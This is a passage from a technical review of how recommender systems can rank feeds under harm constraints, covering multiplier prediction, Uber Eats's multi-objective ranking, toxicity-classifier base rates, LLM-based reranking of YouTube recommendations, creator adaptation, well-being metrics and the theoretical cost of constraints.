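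The test also showed that software can meet a limit while defeating its purpose. In a version that set minimums only for views, an important but unpopular box got plenty of views, but its click rate fell by 13%. The system had been showing it mainly to members who rarely clicked on anything, because that lost the fewest clicks elsewhere. Adding a minimum number of clicks fixed the problem. A cap on total harm has a similar weakness, because the software will cut harm wherever doing so reduces engagement least, which may not be where the harm is worst.

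Multipliers also vary with which visits are sampled. Basu and colleagues reduced this variation by a factor of about 100, partly by adjusting the sampled predictions so that their averages matched those of the whole population. When individual members also have their own limits, the shared multiplier still comes from the offline stage, and the software solves a small extra problem for each member.

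### When posts affect one another

Scoring posts separately assumes that the value of one doesn't depend on the others, which is often false. Someone who has just read one post is less likely to click on a similar one directly below it. Basu, Chatterjee and Saha (2016), in *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations*, extended the LinkedIn approach to cover this, but this takes much more computation. Even without interactions between posts, keeping track of five slots and ten items would cut the number of users their solver could handle from 2 million to 40,000. Interactions make the problem harder still, so they solved an approximation, which they tested only in simulations.

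In 2026, Li and colleagues built a re-ranking system for Bilibili that handles interactions between items by scoring whole lists. It starts with a ranked list of ordinary videos and tries one advertisement in every permitted position. A neural network scores each list, and the system keeps the best. It then compares versions with no advertisement, one, two, or a large-format one. It discards lists that break the rules and abandons a partly built list if even its best possible score would be too low to win.

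In a 14-day live test, the system raised advertising revenue per thousand views by 6.8% and session length by 3.2%. It broke no rules and answered nearly all requests within 40 milliseconds. This live result is the main evidence, because the paper's public benchmark tables contain placeholders instead of scores. The paper's proof that the method finds the best permitted list also assumes that the system scores every such list, but the described system keeps only one list after the first stage.

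This approach is fast because two advertisements can go in only a limited number of places. It would also work well for a rule like "no more than two borderline posts per feed." A cap on total predicted harm would narrow the search much less, because every post has some harm score and a huge number of combinations could stay under the limit.

### Predicting the multipliers

If a cap applies to each user's feed separately, one shared multiplier isn't enough, because a user whose candidate posts are mostly harmless needs little or no penalty, while another may need a large one. Computing each user's multipliers exactly would mean solving a new optimization problem on every visit. In *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*, Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022) predict the multipliers instead. They first solve the problem exactly for a sample of users offline. When a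 new user arrives, the software finds the ten most similar users in the sample and averages their multipliers, giving the closest ones the most weight.

They tested this on film ratings, with 750 users in the sample and 250 held back. The largest task was to rank 1,000 films for each user under five constraints. Four required a minimum share of exposure for films with gay characters, films about race, films about freedom of speech, and science fiction. Exposure counts high positions more. Each minimum was 10% when the list had 50 films and 1.5% when it had all 1,000. The fifth constraint required the average release year, weighted by exposure, to be 1990 or later.

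| Method | Compliance, compared with predicted multipliers | Computing time, compared with predicted multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact multipliers for each user | 2 percentage points higher | About 4,400 times as long |
| One average set for everyone | 15 points lower | About 0.4 times as long |
| No constraints | 82 points lower | About 0.05 times as long |

These figures average over lists of 50, 500 and 1,000 films. For the longest list, they imply roughly 20 milliseconds with predicted multipliers and well over a minute with exact ones. Predicted and exact multipliers gave lists of the same predicted quality. Dropping the constraints altogether improved quality by only about 0.3%. (A footnote in the paper has this difference the other way round, but removing a constraint cannot lower the best achievable score.)

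So speed is no longer a good reason to avoid constraints on individual feeds. The tiny loss of quality is less informative about real feeds. Each list contained all 1,000 candidate films, so the constraints could change only their order. Quality was measured by ratings that a model predicted, and nobody used the lists. Requiring a little science fiction is also quite different from removing posts that hold people's attention because they are hostile.

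### A commercial success at Uber Eats

The clearest evidence that ranking for several aims can pay comes from food delivery. Wang, Tao and Zhang (2024), in *Recommending for a Multi-Sided Marketplace*, describe the system behind the Uber Eats homepage, which they built while working for Uber. The previous system ranked restaurants by the probability of an order. The new one was designed to maximise orders while keeping three other totals above set minimums, and it scores each restaurant as

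$$c+\lambda_r\,c\,r+\lambda_b\,c\,b+\lambda_e\,e$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the customer orders, $r$ is the probability that a customer who orders will order again within 28 days, and $b$ is the expected size of the order in dollars. The last term, $e$, measures the uncertainty in the system's estimate of the restaurant's appeal, so it is highest for restaurants that few customers have seen.

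The final weights were 0.6, 0.002 and 1.3. Suppose two restaurants each have a 50% chance of a repeat order and a $30 bill. The established one has a 2% chance of an order, with an uncertainty of 0.005, and the new one has a 1.5% chance, with an uncertainty of 0.015. The established restaurant scores 0.034 and the new one 0.040, so the new one appears first.

Uber tested the system for 28 days in June 2019 on 2% of its customers worldwide. The extra aims alone raised the average order value by 0.5%, repeat orders within 14 days by 0.7%, and orders per customer by 0.8%. New restaurants got twice as many orders, and the test detected no fall in the share of visits that led to an order. Wang and colleagues put the gain at $1.3 million a week, or $1.5 million with a better method of ranking rows of restaurants alongside single ones. A 2022 draft, *Recommending for a Three-Sided Food Delivery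 Marketplace*, calls the $1.5 million revenue in one place and gross bookings in another. Uber keeps only part of gross bookings, which are what customers pay, so its own gain could be less than $1.5 million.

The Uber result shows that constrained ranking can serve commercial aims, but it provides no evidence about social harm. Uber chose all four aims because it expected them to make money in the long run. Helping new restaurants also required little sacrifice, since they accounted for less than 0.3% of orders.

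### Choosing the number

Uber derived its formula from an optimization problem with minimums, but calculating the weights from those minimums would have taken too much computing, so the team tested weights directly. It first estimated each weight's effect by replaying old sessions in which Uber had ranked restaurants at random. Small weights on the extra aims appeared to lose Uber almost no orders, so the team then tested values from that range live.

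Testing a range of weights like this shows the trade-off at each step. Raising the weight on order size from zero to 0.01 increased the average order by 2.2% and cut the share of visits that led to an order by 0.8%. At 0.1, the average order was 0.4% smaller than with no weight. Wang and colleagues suggest that a page full of expensive restaurants led regular customers to use the search box and discouraged new ones. The replay had not predicted this, because randomly ordered pages almost never contain only expensive restaurants. A large harm weight could likewise produce feeds unlike any in a firm's records, so it needs a live test too.

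A second approach is to set the largest loss of engagement the firm will tolerate, then raise the weight on harm until engagement falls by that much. Uber had a similar tolerance for its order rate. Its tests could detect a relative fall of 0.15%, and the company would accept a smaller loss in return for substantial gains elsewhere. Setting a limit first makes a change easier to approve, but the limit then determines how much harm is removed. Losses too small to detect can also add up. Ten changes that each lowered the order rate by 0.14% would together lower it by about 1.4%.

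The third approach, which Basu and colleagues used for complaints, is to set the target and have the software compute the weight. LinkedIn's earlier system based its minimums on existing traffic, for example 95% of the views a box already received. A firm could similarly cap predicted harm at 95% of its current level and tighten the cap in stages.

If a firm knew exactly how engagement falls as harm falls, all three approaches could lead to the same feed. But firms know only a few points on that curve, mostly for short-run engagement. Ideally, a firm would choose the weights that maximise long-run retention, then decide how much further to reduce harm for the public's sake, but Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed way of estimating those weights. Testing every combination of five values for each of ten weights would require nearly ten million versions of the feed.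 Halving the effect a test must detect also roughly quadruples the number of users it needs. Tests on clicks can save time by moving users to whichever version is winning, but retention tests must keep users on one version for a long time.

Uber's repeat-order prediction avoids some of this work, but it gives a high score to a restaurant popular with loyal customers even if the restaurant did nothing to make them loyal. The live test showed that including the prediction helped over a few weeks, but not that 0.6 is the best weight or that the gain lasts.

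Engineers can calculate how much the firm loses at a given weight, but someone else usually decides whether that loss is acceptable. At LinkedIn, Agarwal and colleagues first asked product managers and executives how much a click on one box was worth compared with a click on another. The team found it easier to get answers about how much traffic each box should receive. That favours harm targets over harm weights, since a manager who can't say how many likes would offset one abusive post may still be able to say that abuse should fall by a fifth. LinkedIn's business side also waived the minimum views for two popular boxes once they had minimum clicks. Uber likewise set its own tolerance for lost orders. In both accounts, everyone with a say in the trade-off worked for the firm.

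## How can harm be measured well enough to be penalised?

A penalty can work only as well as the harm score it uses, no matter who chooses the harm weight. A damaging post that scores zero keeps its place in the feed. If a harmless post scores high, the platform gives up engagement without reducing any harm.

### What a toxicity score means

A toxicity classifier is a model that predicts how likely people are to find a text rude, hostile or hateful. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

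Perspective scores each text between 0 and 1. Its documentation, quoted on the code page of a similar classifier from the company Unitary, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the text as toxic, so it does not measure severity. A crude insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat, and a penalty proportional to the score would then be larger for the insult.

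Perspective API's scores are doubtful even as estimates of how likely a comment is to be toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, and point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real feed resembles. The training labels also differ from the published definition. Under the definition in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, published by Perspective API, a comment is toxic only if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive someone out of a discussion, but labellers could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone.

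A classifier's user has to pick a threshold to get a yes-or-no label. Social scientists often start at 0.7, and Unitary suggests the same for its own models, depending on which kind of mistake matters more. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers mostly chose thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

### When harm is rare

Suppose 1% of posts are harmful, and a classifier flags 80% of the harmful posts and 5% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, but they would look good in a test. Out of 100,000 posts, the result is:

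| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

A platform that demotes every flagged post demotes about six harmless posts for each harmful one, so 86% of its demotions are mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, only one flagged post in 17 would be harmless. If every demotion loses the same amount of engagement, 86% of the lost engagement comes from demoting harmless posts, and a better classifier could reduce harm by the same amount while losing much less engagement.

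A higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more harmful ones. If the classifier flagged 50% of harmful posts and 0.5% of harmless ones, it would flag 500 harmful posts and 495 harmless ones, but miss the other 500 harmful posts.

A penalty avoids the threshold but still needs a correction for rarity. Suppose a score $s$ is an accurate probability on a half-and-half dataset, and harmful and harmless posts in the feed otherwise resemble those in the dataset. If a share $\pi$ of the feed is harmful, the true probability $P$ satisfies

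$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With $\pi=0.01$, a score of 0.7 means a 2.3% chance of harm, and a score of 0.99 means a 50% chance. The second post is about 22 times as likely to be harmful, but a penalty proportional to the raw score would be only 1.4 times as large. To correct this, a platform has to estimate how common harm is by having people label a random sample of posts.

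*HateDay* (2024) tested publicly available hate speech detection models on 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day in September 2022. The models did far worse on these tweets than on standard academic datasets, especially in non-European languages. One reason was that they were poor at distinguishing hateful posts from merely offensive ones.

The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. An early version of Perspective gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which it flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate, but missed hate that takes background knowledge to recognise. Perspective scores a short text without information about who is speaking to whom. A penalty based on such scores could reduce the reach of the people it was supposed to protect.

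### Asking viewers

A platform can ask users about a post instead of classifying its text. An item-level survey asks a random sample of users about one post, such as whether it was worth their time. Few posts get any answers, so the platform trains a model to predict the answers for the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys.

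One of those platforms reported that predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions are too weak to judge a single post, but small improvements add up when a system ranks millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

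Surveys have an advantage over reports and "see less" buttons because they can sample users at random. Few people use the reports and buttons, and some use them strategically against opponents. But survey results depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked whether a post made the respondent angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. Most answers on five-point scales were 4 or 5, so YouTube made most of its options positive, up to "absolutely outstanding".

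Surveys about the viewer's own experience also miss harm to others, such as the attacks on opponents that remained in Milli and colleagues' rebuilt timelines. Questions about other people, such as Facebook's "good for the world", are meant to capture this harm, but they still rely on the viewer's opinion of what is good for everyone else.

### Sources, audiences and warnings

Other measures score the source of a post instead of its content. Facebook has scored websites by "click gap", which uses how much traffic a site gets from outside Facebook, and by how central the site is in the web's network of links. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages aimed at Black, Christian and Native Americans, mainly by reposting copied material. A copied inspirational quote contains nothing for a hostile-language classifier to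 flag. Source scores work well against this kind of spam but are poor at catching a hateful post from an established account.

A platform can also look at who approves of a post. An approach called bridging favours content that people on opposing sides value, or that has traits thought to ease division. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language. Researchers have since tried bridging rankers on live feeds. Approval across parties is an incomplete measure of harm, because Democrats and Republicans can both enjoy a post that demeans a small third group.

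Some communities label sensitive material themselves. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) combines such labels with records of what people liked. Its first dataset joins 22.9 million film ratings to warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where users vote on whether a film contains any of 137 things, such as blood or a parent's death. The second covers 306,111 works of fan fiction, with 36 types of warning and 45.9 million public likes.

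Kovacs and colleagues then compared the share of a user's top 100 recommendations that carried a warning with the share in the user's own history. In both datasets, the personalised algorithm amplified warnings less than recommending popular works or choosing at random. This is weak evidence that personalisation is safe, because the algorithms were very poor at predicting what people liked. Only about two in a thousand top-ten film recommendations matched a film the user had rated highly in the held-back data. Nearly 79% of the film-and-warning pairs also had no votes, so obscure films could look harmless because nobody had checked them.

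The datasets also do not record which warnings each person wants to avoid, and exposure is often welcome. In a sample of 1,000 fan-fiction readers, 73% interacted more with works labelled as pornography than with works without the label. To measure unwanted exposure, a platform would need to ask users what they want to avoid.

### Language models as judges

A language model can process a whole transcript and apply a written definition of harm, so it can detect framing that keyword-based methods miss. A platform can use the model to give each post a harm score or to rank the posts directly.

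*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach on YouTube recommendations. It used the viewing histories of US adults from 2021 and 2022. An earlier team had replayed these histories through automated accounts to collect the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each one. This gave 9,848 politically focused sessions from 97 people. For each session, a language model received the titles and short summaries of the last ten videos and the 30 recommended ones, then reordered the recommendations.

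One prompt's only criterion was that videos fit the user's recent history. The other added instructions to include legitimate views from across the political spectrum where possible, and to rank conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise harmful videos lower, even if they seemed related to the user's interests. Nobody retrained the models, and neither prompt contained a numerical harm weight.

The table shows results for right-leaning sessions, which supplied most of the data. Each number is the chance that a video of the given type ranks above one that isn't of that type, so 0.5 means no preference.

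| Ranking | Most similar to the next video watched | Same topic as history | Same political side | Conspiratorial or extremist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relevance only, GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Relevance only, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Relevance only, Qwen3.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| With social instructions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
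| With social instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| With social instructions, Qwen3.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Ranking for relevance alone moved videos that matched the user's politics higher on all three models. On two of them, it also promoted conspiratorial and extremist videos, raising their share of the top five from 20% to 35%, with higher positions given more weight. The rise on the third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could be due to chance. In a separate test, that model refused 590 of 600 requests to rank by political side, so its built-in restrictions may explain the different result.

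With the social instructions, the share fell to between 10% and 15%. Most of the gain in relevance also disappeared, though relevance stayed equal to or slightly above that of YouTube's own order. Despite the instruction, the top ten were not measurably more politically diverse than YouTube's.

The re-ranked lists matched YouTube's on relevance, but using them could still reduce YouTube's profit. Relevance here meant similarity to the video the person watched next, which YouTube does not appear to maximise. In the few sessions where that next video was among the candidates, YouTube ranked it well above chance. Nobody used the re-ranked lists, so their effect on viewing time is unknown.

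Writing the aim as an instruction also has a drawback. The same words lowered the score for conspiratorial and extremist videos to 0.43 on one model and 0.24 on another. In effect, each model applied a different harm weight. Engineers can discover that weight only by testing, and it could change if they change the model.

GPT-4o-mini produced the harm labels. In a test on 300 videos whose labels people had settled on, it flagged 88% of the problematic ones, but 38% of the videos it flagged were not problematic. Much of the difficulty lies in defining harm. Before settling their differences, the two human labellers had an agreement score of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The much newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.42 for agreement with the final human labels, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, so better models may not help much when people disagree about what counts as harmful.

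### Who decides what counts as harm?

A serious objection to harm penalties is that, because of this disagreement, they can make a political judgement look like a technical measurement. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* attributes disputes over toxicity to differences in experience, culture and views on free speech. In the YouTube data, most videos labelled conspiratorial or extremist leaned right, so a penalty on them would mainly affect right-leaning videos. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether this skew comes from the videos, the definition or the labeller.

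Leaving harm out of the formula is also a judgement, since it sets the harm weight at zero. Platforms could give the people affected a say in how harm is measured. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that metrics can create an illusion of objectivity, and suggests showing people pairs of posts and using their choices of which should rank higher to help define the metric. This would make the measure more legitimate, but a majority could still choose to count a minority's ordinary speech as harmful. Platforms have a better case for penalising narrow categories that people can recognise consistently than for penalising "divisive politics" as a whole.

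### Creators adapt

People who post for attention will also change their posts to avoid a penalty. Some of these changes are evasion, such as disguising key words. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a writer who knew this could have put abuse after a polite opening.

Adaptation can also do some good, as Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*. In their model, each creator has a post they sincerely want to write, $x$, and can shift it to $z$ to follow a harmful trend. If the post passes the filter, a simplified version with a single dimension gives the creator

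$$z-c\,(z-x)^2$$

where $c$ is the cost of departing from what they meant. A filtered post earns nothing from the trend. Without a filter, the best choice is to shift by $1/(2c)$. With $c=0.5$, a creator whose sincere post is at 0.4 would move to 1.4. If the filter removes everything above 1, the creator stops at 1, which is closer to the sincere post. A creator at −0.5 still moves to 0.5, because the filter never affects them.

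The filter therefore restrains people near its boundary. It reduces distortion most when many posts lie there, but it then also blocks more speech. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best compromise is NP-hard even for simple filters, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They offer an approximate method, which they tested only on artificial data.

A penalty would put pressure on more creators. If demotion cut the reward for following the trend by 40%, every creator in this example would shift by 0.6 instead of 1, including the one at −0.5.

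All of this assumes that the filter measures the right thing and that creators cannot evade it. The usual defence against evasion is to keep updating the measure, but this makes results hard to compare over time. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, a toxicity classifier, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A platform under a legal harm cap could therefore appear to halve its harm by changing versions, even if its feeds stayed the same. An auditor would need to score old and new feeds with the same version and check both sets of scores against fresh human labels.

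### Steering by well-being

A more ambitious approach is to measure how people's lives are going. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposes that companies identify the community a system affects, involve its members in choosing a well-being metric, use that metric to judge managers or guide the algorithm, and adjust as results come in. The metric might cover life satisfaction, or tolerance between groups, which individual scores can't fully capture. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* goes further, proposing a recommender that maximises a collective well-being metric over the long term.

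Such outcomes are hard to connect to a feed because life satisfaction changes over months and for many reasons unrelated to social media. As with retention, companies therefore use a stand-in that they can predict for each post. Stray describes how Facebook began in 2018 to favour posts likely to prompt "meaningful social interactions", citing research that active use of social media is better for people than passive scrolling. Stray found no public evaluation of whether well-being improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 internal survey of 100,000 people that compared users with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being.

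They report that ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Large platforms can find that many people, but the experiment would show only that the change as a whole had an effect, not which posts caused it, and it would miss effects that spread to the comparison group.

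Stray also discusses comparing users with non-users before and after a change, which could detect slower effects. But if a feed makes a town more hostile, the comparison would understate the harm, because people there who never open the app suffer too.

Platforms can improve narrow outcomes more easily than broad ones. An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. One platform at the workshop found it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that making people's lives better overall was very hard. For now, it makes more sense to put narrow measures of harm in the ranking formula and use broad well-being measures to check the feed's effects over many months.

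## When do models and simulations predict that a constraint costs little?

Even with a perfect measure of harm, a firm would want to know how much it has to give up to reduce that harm. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, define the cost of a constraint as the best reward the platform could get without it, minus the best reward it could get with it:

$$C=\max_{Z\in\mathcal Z}R(Z)-\max_{Z\in\mathcal Z_{\text{ok}}}R(Z)$$

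Here $\mathcal Z$ is the set of feeds the platform could show, $\mathcal Z_{\text{ok}}$ is the subset that satisfies the constraint, and $R$ is the reward, which could be clicks, time spent or revenue. In the four-post example, the best feed had a reward of 19 and the best feed with a harm of 0.6 or less had a reward of 16, so capping the harm of each feed lowered the best possible reward by 3.

A constraint can't raise the maximum profit a firm could earn, because it removes possible feeds and adds none. It can raise the firm's actual profit only if the firm wasn't already choosing its most profitable feed, for instance because it was maximising this week's clicks instead of long-run retention.

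A constraint reduces a feed's value only slightly when many feeds are nearly as good as the best one and at least one of them satisfies the constraint. Suppose a feed shows ten posts out of several hundred. The best post is worth 10.00, and each post after it is worth 0.01 less than the one before. If the third and seventh posts are harmful, the platform can replace them with the eleventh and twelfth and lose only 0.13% of the feed's value. If the top fifty posts are all harmful, it has to start from the fifty-first and loses 5%. If values dropped by 0.1 per post, the second loss would be over 50%. The loss therefore depends on how quickly value falls as the platform moves down the list and how far down it has to go.

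### Passing an audit with a varied feed

Cen and Shah study rules that require a platform to treat certain pairs of users similarly. For example, a rule might require left-leaning and right-leaning users to get similar medical articles about COVID-19. An auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in their politics, runs the platform's algorithm on both users in each pair, and tests whether their feeds are statistically distinguishable. The auditor doesn't need the code or anyone's personal data.

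The simplest version of the test compares averages. Suppose each article has a political position between −10 and 10, each feed contains $m$ articles, and the positions within a feed have standard deviation $\sigma$. The platform passes if

$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma^2}<\frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_1(1-\varepsilon)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two feeds' average positions and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk of failing a platform that complies. At $\varepsilon=5\%$, the $\chi^2$ term is 3.84, so with 50 articles the averages may differ by up to 0.39 standard deviations. If the left-leaning user's feed averages −1 and the right-leaning user's averages 1, a platform with $\sigma=3$ fails, because the gap is 0.67 standard deviations. If it adds articles from both ends of the scale until $\sigma=6$, the gap shrinks to 0.33 and the platform passes, though neither average has moved.

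If engagement depends only on a feed's average position, this extra variety doesn't reduce it. Cen and Shah prove a more general version: the constraint doesn't lower the platform's reward if the reward doesn't depend on some feature of the feed that the platform can vary enough to pass the test, and if the pool of available content is rich enough. The result depends almost entirely on the first condition. If partisans close the app when they see an article from the other side, engagement depends on variety too, and the constraint reduces it. Cen and Shah ran no experiments, so they can't say how common such users are. Their audit also limits differences between feeds rather than harm, so two equally abusive feeds would pass.

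A follow-up, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023), compares each user's ranked feed with a baseline feed for the same user, such as the chronological one. It again argues that the platform needn't lose much, but acknowledges that the baseline for someone who follows conspiracy theorists would include conspiracy theories. This is a serious problem for harm reduction, because Facebook's near-chronological feed in 2020 contained far more untrustworthy content than its ranked one.

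### Providers who leave

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which a constraint's benefits make up for its losses. In the model, content providers leave the platform if they get too little engagement, so giving every user the best match now can leave some users with no good match later.

Their smallest example has six users and three providers, and each provider needs two users per period to stay. Users 1 and 2 are a perfect match for provider 1, user 4 for provider 2, and user 6 for provider 3, with each perfect match worth 2. User 3 is almost indifferent between providers 1 and 2 (1.1 against 0.9), as is user 5 between providers 2 and 3.

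| Matching | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Provider 3 | Total reward, first period | Total reward, each later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match today | Users 1, 2, 3 | Users 4, 5 | User 6 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Keep every provider | Users 1, 2 | Users 3, 4 | Users 5, 6 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Under the short-sighted matching, provider 3 leaves after one period and user 6 gets nothing of value from then on. Keeping every provider lowers value by 0.4 in the first period and raises it by 1.6 in every later one. A two-week launch test that ended before provider 3 left would record only the 0.4 loss.

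Mladenov and colleagues then simulated larger platforms. When some topics were much more popular than others, constrained matching raised the average number of surviving providers from 34.4 to 42.0. Average user welfare, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, improved from −5.68 to −3.40. The gains were smaller when topics were equally popular. Constrained matching also beat short-sighted matching in simulations built from film ratings and from a 2010 record of who followed whom on Twitter. Some of the best-served users were worse off because the platform sent them to second-best providers to keep those providers in business.

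The sacrifice was smaller when users had diminishing returns, meaning that a second good recommendation added less than the first. This is another example of the near-tie condition, because a recommendation that adds little can be moved with little loss.

Mladenov and colleagues assume that users' interests never change, that the platform knows those interests exactly, that providers don't act strategically, and that satisfied users are engaged users in the long run. The model doesn't include harmful content and treats all providers alike, so the same method would rescue a niche conspiracy channel as readily as a niche science channel.

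### Does it help if people want different things?

In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) study a rule that guarantees every item a minimum amount of useful exposure. They set this minimum as a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest level the platform could guarantee to all items at once, and measure the loss to users by how far the worst-off user falls short of getting their favourite item.

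Suppose there are two items, and half the users love one while half love the other. Giving everyone their favourite already exposes both items, so a rule requiring exposure for both doesn't make users worse off. If everyone loves the same item, users lose almost as much as the other item gains in exposure. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for two groups with opposite tastes, the loss to users is smallest when the groups are the same size and rises as either group comes to dominate.

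The rule can hurt users much more when the platform doesn't know their tastes. Suppose half the known users love horror films, half love romances, and nobody much likes the films in between. The platform knows nothing about a new user, so it averages everyone's tastes and predicts a lukewarm response to every film. It then loses the least predicted utility by giving the in-between films their required exposure among new users, whose tastes are actually as strong as anyone's. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, without the rule, such misjudgements need not take away more than half of the worst-off user's utility, but with it the loss can approach 100%. A cap on total harm could burden new users similarly, much as LinkedIn's system shifted its unpopular box to members who rarely clicked.

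Greenwood and colleagues tested this with a recommender they built for computer science preprints. They measured utility by the similarity between a new paper's text and a reader's own earlier papers, and repeatedly drew 200 papers and 500 readers from a much larger pool. Readers lost fairly little utility until $\gamma$ reached about 0.9, after which the loss rose steeply. The loss was larger among readers with similar interests. When they treated a tenth of the readers as unknown, those readers did badly with or without the rule, and on average the rule did not increase the loss from misjudging them. The theorem's worst case therefore did not appear in this data.

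Borgs and colleagues get the opposite result about diversity with a personalisation cap, which requires every user to see a fraction $\gamma$ of each category's average share. In a test on film ratings, they report only minor losses of utility, but the losses were larger for a group of romance lovers and thriller lovers than for one of horror lovers and thriller lovers, and larger again when all 18 genres were included.

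The two results are compatible because the rules differ. Greenwood and colleagues require each item to reach somebody, while Borgs and colleagues require each user to see some of everything. Differences in taste make the first rule easy to satisfy and the second hard. Suppose there are two equal camps, and each user gets 1 from their own side's content and 0 from the other's. The exposure rule then doesn't reduce total utility, but the personalisation cap at $\gamma=0.5$ reduces it by 25% because a quarter of everyone's feed is worthless to them.

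The losses on films were probably small because people who love thrillers don't hate romances. If someone rates thrillers at 0.8 and romances at 0.7 on average, replacing a quarter of the thrillers with romances lowers the average rating by about 3%. The ratings also cover only films that people chose to watch, so someone who avoids romances but liked the one they saw would appear to enjoy the genre. Political content is likely to divide people more sharply, and Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that filter bubbles in films are probably less harmful than those in political news.

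### Tests on YouTube data

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Competing Objectives for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning with Imperfect Data*, looked at 39,817 videos that YouTube's algorithm had promoted. They scored each video's profit $p$ as the logarithm of its views divided by 100,000, so that videos with fewer views than that count as losses. They scored its quality $w$ as 0.05 minus the predicted probability that the video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory, which puts the median video at zero. The platform then promotes a video if

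$$(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha\,w\ge0$$

At $\alpha=0$ only profit matters, and a higher $\alpha$ gives quality more weight. The fuller version of the analysis, *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020), scores quality as 0.95 minus the conspiracy probability. There, the first small increase in $\alpha$ from 0 raised average quality by 1.1% and reduced engagement by 0.1%. Starting from $\alpha=0.8$, raising quality by a further 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%, so each 1% gain in quality lost more than a hundred times as much engagement as it did at the start.

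The first step reduces profit only slightly because it changes the decision only for videos close to breaking even. A conspiracy video with 101,000 views, for example, has a profit score close to zero, so the platform loses almost nothing by not promoting it. This should hold quite generally, because any firm that has ignored harm completely will probably have some harmful content that earns it very little. The percentages are less reliable. Because of the logarithm, a video with ten million views counts only twice as much as one with a million, which understates the profit lost by dropping a hit. But the analysis also leaves out that people who don't see the hit would probably watch something else, which would reduce the loss.

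Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, change the links between videos. Each video in their model recommends a fixed number of others. A viewer starts at a random video, follows recommendations at random, and quits with a fixed probability after each one. At a quitting probability of 5%, the average viewer watches 20 videos. A video's exposure score $e_i$ is the total harm that a viewer who starts there can expect to see:

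$$e_i=h_i+\sum_j p_{ij}\,e_j$$

where $h_i$ is the video's own harm and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going on from video $i$ to video $j$. A harmless video can therefore have a high score if it leads to harmful ones. Replacing a recommendation of $j$ with one of $k$ reduces total exposure by roughly

$$(\text{expected visits to } i)\times p_{ij}\times(e_j-e_k)$$

The algorithm, called Gamine, repeatedly makes the swap that it estimates will reduce exposure most. It can also reject any swap that would lower the relevance of a video's recommendations too much. Coupette and colleagues measure relevance with NDCG, a standard score between 0 and 1 that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of a list. A relevant item counts for 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third.

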